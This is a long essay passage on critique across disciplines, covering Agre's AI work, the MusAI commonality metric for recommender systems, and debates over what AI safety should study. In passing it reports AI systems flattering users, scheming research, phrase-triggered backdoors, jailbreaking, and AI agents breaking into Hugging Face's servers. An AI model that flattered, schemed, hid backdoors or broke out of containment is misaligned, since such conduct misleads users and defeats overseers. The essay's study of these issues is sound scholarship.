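Agre also criticised the programs themselves. Both RA and Pengi had an overhead view of their worlds, as if from no particular place. RA identified blocks by the names written on them, and Pengi had no body, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. He and Chapman had hoped to remove the confusion between the world and a program's representation of it, but some of it remained.

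Colleagues told Agre to prove his ideas by using them to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He came to think this was nearly impossible, because researchers could describe any working program in the old terms, as planning. Soon after Pengi, they were discussing "reactive planning". An engineer could reply that without some such test, nobody can tell a deep criticism from a vague one. Agre partly accepts this, since he values building things as a way of learning. He gave up hoping for a revolution and recommended that researchers study where a technical method gets stuck and ask which assumption caused the trouble. He uses "critical technical practice" to mean research in which the same people design systems and examine the assumptions behind their designs.

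Because Agre worked in both roles, he needed no partner's consent, but he did need money and patience from others. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and the Pentagon's research agency later funded him too. Both kept paying during months when he read a great deal of philosophy and literary theory. Few doctoral students would probably get such freedom today, and even with it, Agre eventually left the field.

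### From similar songs to shared ones

In 2019 the organisers of the main conference on music information retrieval, the engineering field that analyses and sorts recorded music by computer, invited Born to give a keynote. They wanted advice on attracting people from more disciplines and correcting a bias towards Western male engineers. In *Diversifying MIR* (2020), Born went beyond the question of who works in the field to ask whose music it studies, what it assumes music to be, and whether it should mainly serve the commercial music industry. She also suggested that music recommendation could aim for diversity instead of similarity.

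Born now directs MusAI, a research programme on music and AI funded by the European Research Council. Its progress report, *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, published on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, lists nine projects for the programme's first three years, 2021 to 2024. One concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, films or books a platform shows each user.

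Researchers usually judge a recommender system by how well it fits individual taste. Using records of what people have rated or played, they check whether the system puts the items each person liked near the top of that person's list. A common score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for a liked item in first place than for one in tenth. Researchers average the scores over all users. Companies also count clicks and listening time. Born and Diaz (2024) point out in *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* that this suits their business, because satisfied listeners hear more advertisements and keep their subscriptions.

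The project team consisted of two computer scientists, Andres Ferraro and Fernando Diaz, and two researchers from the social sciences and humanities, Born and Gustavo Ferreira. They spent a year teaching one another the relevant background. They agreed that recommendations should suit individual listeners, but objected to making this the only aim. Recommendations to millions of people gradually change what a whole society knows and likes, and averaging individual scores cannot show this effect. Born and Diaz also reject the assumption that listeners' tastes are already fixed. Tastes develop through listening, so a system based only on past choices helps shape what people will want later.

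To find a different aim, the team turned to public service broadcasters such as the BBC, which Born had studied for two decades. These broadcasters try to give the whole population some shared experiences, including of minority cultures. The team calls this goal "cultural citizenship", which roughly means that people from every group can see themselves represented in their society's culture and get to know the cultures of others.

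One objection is that this is paternalistic, since a listener who wants only more of the same has not asked for a cultural education. Born and Diaz deny that their position is elitist, arguing that it applies to pop as much as to classical music. They want human editors, accountable to communities that know the music well, to choose what to promote. This only partly answers the objection, because someone must still decide which communities count. But platforms already influence taste by choosing what to measure, so the current system is not neutral either.

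### The commonality metric

The team expressed its aim as a number that engineers can calculate. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, define commonality as the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category that editors have chosen, such as films by women:

$$C_g(\pi) = \prod_{u \in U} \Pr(F_{u,g} \mid \pi_u)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

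- $g$ is the chosen category, and $C_g(\pi)$ is the system's commonality for that category.
- $U$ is the set of all users, and $u$ is one of them.
- $\pi_u$ is the ranked list that the system gives to user $u$, and $\pi$ stands for all the users' lists together.
- $F_{u,g}$ is the event that user $u$ becomes familiar with the category.
- $\Pr(F_{u,g} \mid \pi_u)$ is the probability of that event, given the user's list.
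- $\prod$ means that one multiplies these probabilities across all users.

To estimate a user's familiarity, the team asks how much of the category the user will have seen before giving up on the list:

$$\Pr(F_{u,g} \mid \pi_u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,i-1} \; \frac{|\pi_{u,:i} \cap D_g|}{|D_g|}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the list, $i$ is the position at which the user stops, $D_g$ is the set of all items in the category, and $\pi_{u,:i}$ is the first $i$ items on the list. The fraction is the share of the category that the user has seen when they stop. Patience, $\gamma$, is the probability that a user who has looked at one item goes on to the next, so $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{i-1}$ is the probability of stopping at position $i$.

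An invented example with two users shows how the metric works. A catalogue of thousands of films includes one from West Africa, the category the editors want to promote. Ana likes only that film, and Ben likes only a certain thriller. System A puts each user's favourite first, and the West African film sixth on Ben's list. System B puts the West African film first for both users, with the thriller second on Ben's list. Satisfaction is the reciprocal rank of a user's favourite, a standard score that is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, familiarity is almost exactly 1 for a film in first place and $0.5^5$, or about 0.03, for one in sixth.

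| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's satisfaction | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's satisfaction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average satisfaction | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ana's familiarity with the category | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's familiarity with the category | 0.03 | 1 |
| Commonality (the two familiarities multiplied) | 0.03 | 1 |

An engineer who goes by average satisfaction will choose System A, and one who goes by commonality will choose System B.

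Multiplying the familiarities also gives different results from averaging them. Suppose that a third system puts the West African film third on both lists. Each user's familiarity is then 0.25, and commonality is about 0.06, twice that of System A. Yet the average familiarity is only half as high as under System A, and Ana has to look further down her list for the one film she likes. An average lets Ana's high familiarity make up for Ben's low familiarity, whereas a single user whom the system leaves out can bring the product close to zero. The team deliberately chose to multiply, to stress that the whole public should share the experience. This seemingly technical choice expresses a political view about whether a society should spread knowledge of a culture evenly.

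### What the experiments found

Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues first tested the metric on films in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (2022), ranking about twenty recommender systems using a million ratings by 6,040 people. They chose categories that such systems tend to neglect, including films by women, independent films and films from several non-Western regions. They measured how closely the ranking by commonality agreed with rankings by existing scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

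The rankings by commonality and by NDCG tended to disagree (τ = −0.45). The system with the best NDCG had very low commonality, while one that recommended films at random did comparatively well on that measure. This supports the team's claim that engineers who select for personal fit may lose something else. The random system's score also shows that commonality would be a poor guide on its own, since few people would want a service that picks films at random.

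The 2023 paper added music and books, with 18,711 and 7,279 users. It compared commonality with a range of existing measures, including these three:

| Existing measure | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG (fit to individual taste) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Expected intra-list distance (variety within a list) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Expected profile distance (difference from what the user already likes) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

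The conflict with personal fit was no longer consistent. It was weaker for films, close to zero for books and reversed for music. The film ratings were the same as in 2022, but the team had changed how it combined the categories. The first paper averaged commonality across categories, so one unusually high value could dominate the result. The second ranked the systems within each category and added up the ranks. The averaging may therefore have produced part of the strong conflict in the first paper.

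The other two rows raise a different doubt, which is that engineers might not need commonality if it ranks systems much as existing measures of variety do. Ferraro and colleagues answer that the agreement is far from perfect and varies between films, music and books, and that the older measures describe an average user while commonality describes all users together. This is a sound reason to keep the metric for cases where the rankings differ, but in these tests they were often similar.

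The team also tried to raise commonality directly by mixing promoted films into each user's personal list in varying proportions. As the share of promoted films rose, commonality increased and NDCG fell gradually. A platform could therefore choose how much personal fit to give up, which makes the criticism much easier to act on than a general complaint about personalisation.

The experiments did not test whether people become better cultural citizens. They used old ratings, assumed that everyone started with the same knowledge, and had the researchers stand in for the editors. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no later outcome to check the metric against, so its justification depends heavily on argument. Born and Diaz add that current playlists do not tell listeners which songs others are also hearing. Two people may hear the same Senegalese song on the same day without knowing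 it, which is hardly enough for them to form a public.

The argument also applies to chatbots. If a developer averages users' ratings, thousands of pleased users can outweigh a few whom flattery has badly harmed. Multiplying scores across users, as commonality does, would prevent this, but psychologists and engineers would first have to agree on a measure of harm.

### Trials at public broadcasters

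MusAI's progress report says the team is working with the BBC and Radio Canada to trial the metric on their recommender systems. It presents these collaborations, which the team had not expected at the outset, as evidence of "huge impact". They show that two large organisations took the idea seriously. But the report covers the period to September 2024 and gives no results from the trials, and neither broadcaster is known to have adopted the metric for regular use.

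A trial requires more of the translation that took the team a year. In *Recommenders With Values*, BBC staff explain that their editors, who understand public service values, and their data scientists, who understand recommendation, need a common language. Results from old data may also not hold for live users. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a public service media platform. A modern neural network looked likely to predict users' choices best, but in a live comparison a much simpler method did very well on both engagement and measures of public value. This suggests that broadcasters can serve the public without losing their audience.

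### Teaching engineers, and who outranks whom

MusAI's second phase turns to education. In *Prototyping Radically Interdisciplinary Music AI Pedagogies*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Pelinski, Green and Born describe an eight-week course for computing students. The teachers came from anthropology, STS, music studies, creative practice and computing. They wanted students to look beyond technical fixes, describe problems that are both social and technical, and eventually build different systems.

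The critics designed this whole course, while Harvard's ethics modules fit into courses that computer scientists designed. The critics therefore have more room to question what engineers take for granted, but their course probably reaches fewer students. Pelinski and colleagues interviewed students afterwards and report difficulties communicating across disciplines and reconciling humanities and engineering teaching methods. They do not report any change in what the students went on to build.

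In the abstract of her lecture *Music and AI Futures*, Born describes her work with computer scientists as agonistic, with an openness to criticism and a shared wish to get beyond existing disciplines. She also reports "a hierarchy of knowledges between the disciplines researching music", in which technical approaches may eclipse humanistic ones.

This hierarchy did not fully carry over into MusAI, because Born, an anthropologist, had won the grant and led the project. Viseu had not been in charge at Cornell. Even so, the team expressed its criticism as an equation and tested it on standard datasets, as recommender researchers would expect. Agre would have recognised the pressure to do so. Ferraro and colleagues see the danger, and quote a warning that adding social values to formal models cannot fully overcome the models' limits. But the equation gave the BBC something it could try out,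 which an essay against personalisation would not have done.

### Can agonism be respectful?

*On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* calls for agonistic research across the whole of AI. Its seven authors work in fields that include computer science, law, medicine and political studies. Dignum and colleagues argue that building bridges between disciplines leaves each one unchanged and often lets the stronger discipline control the exchange. They also want the humanities and social sciences to change, because these fields have mostly treated intelligence as uniquely human.

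They propose seven principles for funders, reviewers and universities:

1. Recognise that research beyond disciplines makes a distinct contribution to knowledge.
2. Make reviewers of AI research ask why a project used only one discipline.
3. Judge the research by whether it engages the people concerned and contributes to change, more than by citations.
4. Value ideas that could open up a new area of research.
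5. Support researchers who belong to no established discipline.
6. Demand that AI research go beyond technological solutionism.
7. Give the research time.

Much of the language around these principles is conciliatory. Dignum and colleagues say that collaboration rather than competition is central to good research beyond disciplines, and that it requires respect for each discipline's traditions. They justify their proposal partly by the ideal of synthesizing and integrating knowledge, although they set out to go beyond the integrative mode.

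Agonism, as Mouffe defines it, is compatible with respect for colleagues, as is the neighbourliness that Dignum and colleagues adopt from Balmer's group. But agonism is harder to reconcile with respect for traditions. For example, personalisation is a tradition in recommender research, and Born's team could not have proposed commonality while deferring to it.

The second and sixth principles are the most clearly agonistic. The second would make engineers defend a choice they now make without comment. To illustrate the sixth, Dignum and colleagues describe a city that uses AI to improve its traffic lights and so overlooks the option of having fewer cars. A critic who raised that option would be disputing how the problem is framed, as the agonistic mode requires. The other five principles would suit an integrative project just as well. None of the seven provides for the case in which colleagues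 have listened to each other respectfully and still disagree about the goal, when the more powerful side will usually get its way.

### An exchange that went badly

*"You Social Scientists Love Mind Games"* (2019) describes an attempt by David Moats and Nick Seaver, two social scientists who study algorithms, to start a discussion with data scientists who had not already agreed to one. Critics of data science had written a great deal that data scientists seldom used in their work. Moats and Seaver therefore asked practising data scientists to analyse a collection of this criticism with their own tools, such as software that finds the main topics in a large set of texts. They hoped the exercise would lead to a discussion of both the criticism and the limits of the tools. The responses mainly brought out tensions between the two fields, and the title conveys that such an invitation can come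 across as a mind game.

Moats and Seaver's plan was ingenious, but it put the data scientists in a service role, if we judge by who framed the problem. The two critics set the task, chose the texts and planned to draw lessons from the reactions, leaving the data scientists to supply the analysis. The data scientists were also the subjects of the experiment, so some suspicion on their part was reasonable.

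*‘We have opened a can of worms’* (2024) cites Moats and Seaver on the gulf between the two fields and describes a collaboration that started differently. STS scholars at a British research centre held exploratory talks with the leaders of several technical projects until they found that both sides were concerned with how to define misinformation and limit its harm. They then met regularly for about eight months with data scientists building a tool to help moderators find false claims on social media. The two groups examined the tool's possible harms together, and each criticised its own work as well as the other's.

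The subject made criticism risky because STS scholars often show how people construct facts, and conspiracy theorists use similar arguments to dismiss facts they dislike. The group therefore needed to question how an algorithm determines what is true without suggesting that nothing is true. It recommends writing papers together to work through such disagreements, because each side must then put its name to the result.

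This collaboration began after the technical project was funded and ran separately from that project's deadlines. The separation probably made open discussion easier, since nobody's schedule depended on the outcome. It also meant that the data scientists could deliver their tool on time whatever the participants concluded.

### Time, evaluation and willing partners

Agonistic work is slow. Dignum and colleagues say its real results often appear only after five to ten years, when a new community has formed around them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, too quickly for a year of mutual teaching to have helped. But a goal such as user approval can guide many releases, so slow work could still finish in time to change the goal. Slowness is a much stronger objection for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, because on that timeline a better theory in ten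 years would come too late.

The results are also harder to evaluate than a test for flattery, which can be judged by whether it catches the flattering models. Agre's programs ran, but that could not settle whether people live by plans. Dignum and colleagues accept that each project that goes beyond disciplines has to create its own methodology. They would judge it partly by how the wider public receives it, which is a poor safeguard because the public can welcome a bad idea.

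Critics could reduce this problem by stating in advance what would change their minds. For example, Born's team could ask a broadcaster to randomly assign listeners to ordinary or high-commonality recommendations for a year. If the high-commonality group knew no more about other people's music at the end, or had stopped listening, the team would have to revise the metric or its theory of how culture spreads. The trial would show whether the metric helps to produce common experience, though it would not prove that such experience is valuable.

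The hardest objection to answer is that the method depends on willing partners. Conference organisers invited Born's criticism, Ferraro and Diaz chose to spend a year on it, and public broadcasters already believed in the values behind the metric. A commercial platform that profits from personalisation has less reason to listen, and Born and Diaz themselves expect public intervention will probably be necessary. The method may also work best where it is least needed, because the engineers who volunteer for it are likely to be those who already have doubts.

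Funders could make agonistic collaboration a condition of their grants, much as Dignum and colleagues want reviewers to question projects that use only one discipline. But American nanotechnology policy also required integration, and the managers at Cornell met the requirement with a database. A grant condition would have more effect if it gave the critics their own budget and required the engineers to respond in writing to any objection to the project's goal before the design was final.

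## Disputes over what AI safety is about

Critics of AI safety also question the purpose of the whole field and how it frames its problems, and no particular team of engineers has to answer them. Many safety researchers focus on keeping very capable AI systems under control. Their critics would rather start from the companies, governments and workers around those systems, and from the harms people already suffer. Some of the fiercest critics are computer scientists, so the two sides do not correspond to technical and non-technical disciplines.

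### Nelson and Lazar's wider agenda

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and planned a summit on AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, discussed this sudden interest. They noted reports that major AI companies were investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products. They thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about advanced AI, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit its dangers.

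A sociotechnical approach, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, treats an AI system's risks as part of a wider system that includes people and institutions. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar said that "safety" is a normative goal, so the people who define it need deep technical knowledge and an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

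For example, researchers can train a chatbot to flatter less, but a company that profits from long conversations may not keep selling it. Nelson and Lazar consider research on such problems part of AI safety too. They wanted to add to the technical work, not replace it.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion from the meaning of the term in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They argue that if AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, it includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, which safety researchers have often treated as marginal. They want people to judge each such effort on its merits. That principle is reasonable, but it does not imply that every harm deserves equal funding, since harms differ in size and likelihood.

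### The community and its money

How did the narrower framing become so influential? Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues identify four practices that hold the community together:

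- Online forums and career advice bring people in and record what the community knows.
- Forecasts of AI progress give members a reason to work on safety. At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed added that they also help to recruit researchers, especially when progress outruns the forecasts.
- Safety research comes mostly from AI companies and from non-profits that effective altruists fund, increasingly together with universities.
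- Prize competitions draw in other AI researchers, though Ahmed considered them less important than the rest.

Money helped these ideas spread. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Other donors remained. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The article is critical in tone even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

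Publishing on forums and taking grants from friends doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI. The more serious worry is that a mistake could survive because authors, funders and informal reviewers all share it. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with research from 50 years ago on language in apes. They warn that in both cases a small group that expects a striking result may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

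Safety researchers interviewed by Transformer defended working outside the usual academic channels, mainly on the grounds that these are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But the need for speed is a better reason to skip a slow journal than to show a paper only to friends, since an outside critic could read it within a week. The concentration of funding also has an innocent explanation, which is that effective altruists were willing to pay for alignment research early, while government agencies had little interest in it.

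The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered differently at the Stanford workshop, using one of AI safety's own arguments to make a case for wider participation. He and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent who cares about several independent features of the world but can include only some of them in the goal given to a machine. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising this incomplete goal will improve the included features at the expense of the others, eventually making things arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards.

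Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one agent with many people who each care about a different feature, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. If the designers of a recommender system leave out what one group cares about, that group eventually ends up worse off than before. Some of the audience doubted how well the result applies to real systems, because the conclusion may not follow if the features are connected. A group whose interests overlap with those of the people the designers did consult may get some protection by accident. Still, the argument gives engineers a reason to widen participation that does not require them to accept any sociology first.

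### Gebru and Torres against the goal of AGI

The most hostile critique comes from Timnit Gebru, widely known for her dispute with Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their 2024 paper attacks the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform almost any intellectual task. They trace this ambition to seven overlapping movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states their central claim that the values behind the push for AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

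According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the other movements are closely connected to it, and that discriminatory attitudes are still common among the movements' members. Gebru and Torres also argue that warnings of extinction help AGI companies, which can describe themselves as protecting humanity's future while they sell unsafe products, gather power and escape responsibility for present harms.

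Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against its intended use. A system meant to do everything has no specific intended use, so nobody can design tests that establish what people should and should not use it for. They therefore recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems."

The essayist Ozy Brennan responds to the historical argument and to Torres's other writings in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the label picks out some assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but denies that the movements form one ideology. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to settle other planets or enhance human bodies. Gebru and Torres include both the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the bundle, yet Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths, and Yudkowsky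 wants to stop AI research indefinitely. Torres, one of the field's harshest critics, also supports a moratorium and is closer to Yudkowsky on this policy than to most AI companies.

Torres objects that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who may never exist. Brennan's best point is that fear of advanced AI does not depend on longtermism. Most people who fear it expect it well before 2100, when it could kill people alive today, so they have reason to worry even if they assign no value to the distant future. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is over the factual question of how likely AI is to cause such a disaster. This is mostly right about the extinction debate, but it does not answer the charge that companies use the fear of extinction to avoid responsibility, which they could do even if the fear were justified.

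Brennan's reply does not refute the engineering argument either. OpenAI's lack of a test for flattery illustrates that argument, since a general-purpose chatbot can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Developers can still test such a system for particular dangers, and a failed test is a reason to hold it back. Gebru and Torres have a strong case against declaring a general system safe for every use, but a weaker one against research that looks for its faults. That research becomes more necessary if companies build such systems anyway.

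### Four ways of handling the quarrel

Criticism of this kind has not made the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together much. In Roytburg and Miller's study, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one community.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers say. They distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the other community:

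- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the differences, for instance by treating them as community drama. It lets people get on with their work but leaves caricatures of the other side uncorrected.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing conferences and projects while dividing the labour, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. It helps coalitions to form, but problems that concern both groups can be overlooked.
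- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together, for example in workshops where opponents test each other's claims.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. They had a language model score 3,536 of these papers on two scales. The first measured how seriously a paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the second measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The last column below applies the terms of Barry, Born and Weszkalnys to the four forms.

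| Form | Engages with the other field's positions? | Combines the fields' concerns? | Papers | Kind of interdisciplinarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | Contest, often antagonistic |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | Agonistic if the goal is in dispute, otherwise integrative |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 | Mostly separation, with some integration |
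| Disengagement | Little | No | 3,373 | Separation |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Gebru and Torres's paper as an example of confrontation. Gebru and Torres contest basic assumptions, as agonistic work does, but they treat AGI developers as enemies in Mouffe's sense rather than as adversaries with a right to take part. Nelson and Lazar also reject the prevailing framing, but their article is agonistic because they invite technical researchers to help replace it.

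Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend a mild version of critical bridging, even though it is the approach most obviously suited to agonistic work. They want to connect research problems while leaving aside the two communities' worldviews and any differences that may be irreconcilable. A joint study of whether safety tests measure what they are supposed to measure would suit this plan well, and it would be integrative because both fields already want better tests. A debate about whether anyone should build AGI would be more agonistic, but it falls outside the plan.

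The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged is less troubling than it seems. Disengagement is defined as a deliberate refusal, but the scoring also counts specialist papers that had no reason to mention the other field, as may be true of a paper on the mathematics of neural networks that leaves out AI ethics. The scoring was also hard to check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model (Cohen's κ of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, so the final figures are not a fully independent check.

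The small groups are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge (2.14% against 1.19%). This may be because safety researchers have more funding and so less reason to attack, rather than because they are more open-minded. When papers in the three small groups took a position on a particular risk or remedy, a language model classified them as endorsing it in 71% of cases, accepting it with conditions in 26% and contesting it in about 1%, though nobody independently checked this part of the coding.

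### Did the critics change the agenda?

Bo and colleagues write that AI safety took in broader perspectives in response to such criticism, but do not show that the criticism caused this. The clearest sign of a changed agenda is Curtis, Iyer and colleagues' *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), whose 14 authors include the established safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger. The agenda cites Nelson and Lazar and adopts the sociotechnical framing. Its 15 proposals include studying AI accidents in their social setting, finding out what support whistleblowers need, and getting feedback from a wide range of people before companies deploy powerful systems. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues also warn against "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real power over decisions about AI.

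The agenda also shows that a research community can take up such criticism and still lose part of it. Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That is reasonable in a research agenda, but it excludes some of the remedies that critics of corporate power care about most.

Curtis and colleagues might have written much the same agenda without Nelson and Lazar. The agenda grew mostly out of conversations at a 2023 workshop held by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, among people who already wanted the two communities to work together. It also draws on decades of research in STS and on algorithmic fairness. Nelson and Lazar's article may have given a name and some prestige to a change that had already begun.

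AI companies had also started to ask whose values their models should follow. At the Stanford workshop, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study in which focus groups from four marginalised communities in the United States discussed how a model should behave. Researchers turned the discussions into rules, which differed in important ways from those developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a similar project, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and proposed their own. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias.

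These projects partly adopted the critics' framing by treating the choice of values as a matter for the people affected. But the companies chose which decisions to open up, and they did not include the decision whether to build the model. Audience members asked whether a leading AI developer could make such a process legitimate, and whether keeping only the principles with wide support would favour the majority.

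The critics' influence is harder to see in recent funding. The fields covered by the Alignment Project's February 2026 grants are closer to those Irving and Askell asked for in 2019 than to a study of incentives and power. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference brings the two communities together, although Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers tends to put the two communities' topics in separate tracks.

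Other causes could have produced the same changes. OpenAI promised tests for flattery because its product had failed in public. Participants at the Stanford workshop noted that rapid progress had led people in AI safety to focus on dangers in the next five to ten years, which brings their concerns closer to those of AI ethics. Organisations also have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health makes the public more concerned about AI than hearing about extinction does. An organisation that takes this advice will sound more like its critics even if it has accepted none of their arguments.

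Safety research has also influenced AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics papers now deal with jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules) and the deliberate corruption of training data, both of which safety researchers had studied more. Anyone who studies deployed chatbots will come across jailbreaks, so this could happen without either side winning a dispute about framing.

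A historian could separate these causes by comparing drafts of research agendas and funding calls with the dates of the main critiques, and by asking the people who wrote the drafts what changed their minds. Citations are weak evidence, because researchers often cite a well-known article to support something they already planned to do.

### Risks that remain technical

Safety researchers can reply that some dangers would exist no matter who owned the technology. If someone hid a backdoor in a model, so that a certain phrase made it misbehave, a user-run cooperative would need the same technical methods to find the backdoor as a for-profit company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also holds regardless of ownership, since an incomplete goal is dangerous in a public system too.

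In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A company under less commercial pressure might have tested them more cautiously, but someone would still have had to know how to contain a large group of capable agents. No analysis of incentives provides that knowledge. Better institutions can make a company use safeguards only after engineers have invented them.

Nelson and Lazar could accept all of this, because Lazar asks for deep technical work alongside the study of power. It is harder to say what happens when researchers and money are limited. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' common complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are difficult to turn into changes to a model or its training. A funder persuaded by the critics might therefore pay for more discussion of goals and fewer working defences.

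Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data give this worry some support. Of the 91 papers that engaged seriously with the other field, whether by bridging or by confrontation, none was about making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. The engaged papers tended to be about values and governance. They also seemed less likely to contribute methods for making AI systems fairer, though that difference could be due to chance. This does not prove that one kind of work displaced the other, because a philosopher who writes about values would probably not have built a defence against attacks instead. But a funder who rewarded engagement for its own sake could easily end up with less technical work on both robustness and fairness.

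Critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and finds versions of it in a *Nature* editorial and in the philosopher David Thorstad's writing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested whether it holds for public opinion. According to DIZH, a Zurich digital research initiative, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about current problems. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

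That is good evidence against the Distraction Argument as a claim about public opinion, but not as a claim about budgets, because money spent on one problem is unavailable for another even if people worry about both. The safety researchers' complaint also lacks evidence about budgets, which weakens it, because a count of papers does not show where the money would otherwise have gone.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, want to move attention from the worst possible outcomes to how society takes up AI. They argue that this would not neglect the future, because any future with AI will develop out of those conditions. This is persuasive for dangers that build up slowly, such as dependence on a few companies, but less so for a sudden failure. A well-regulated company could still release a model with a fault that nobody knew how to detect, and if the fault were serious enough,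 there would be no chance to correct it in a later version.
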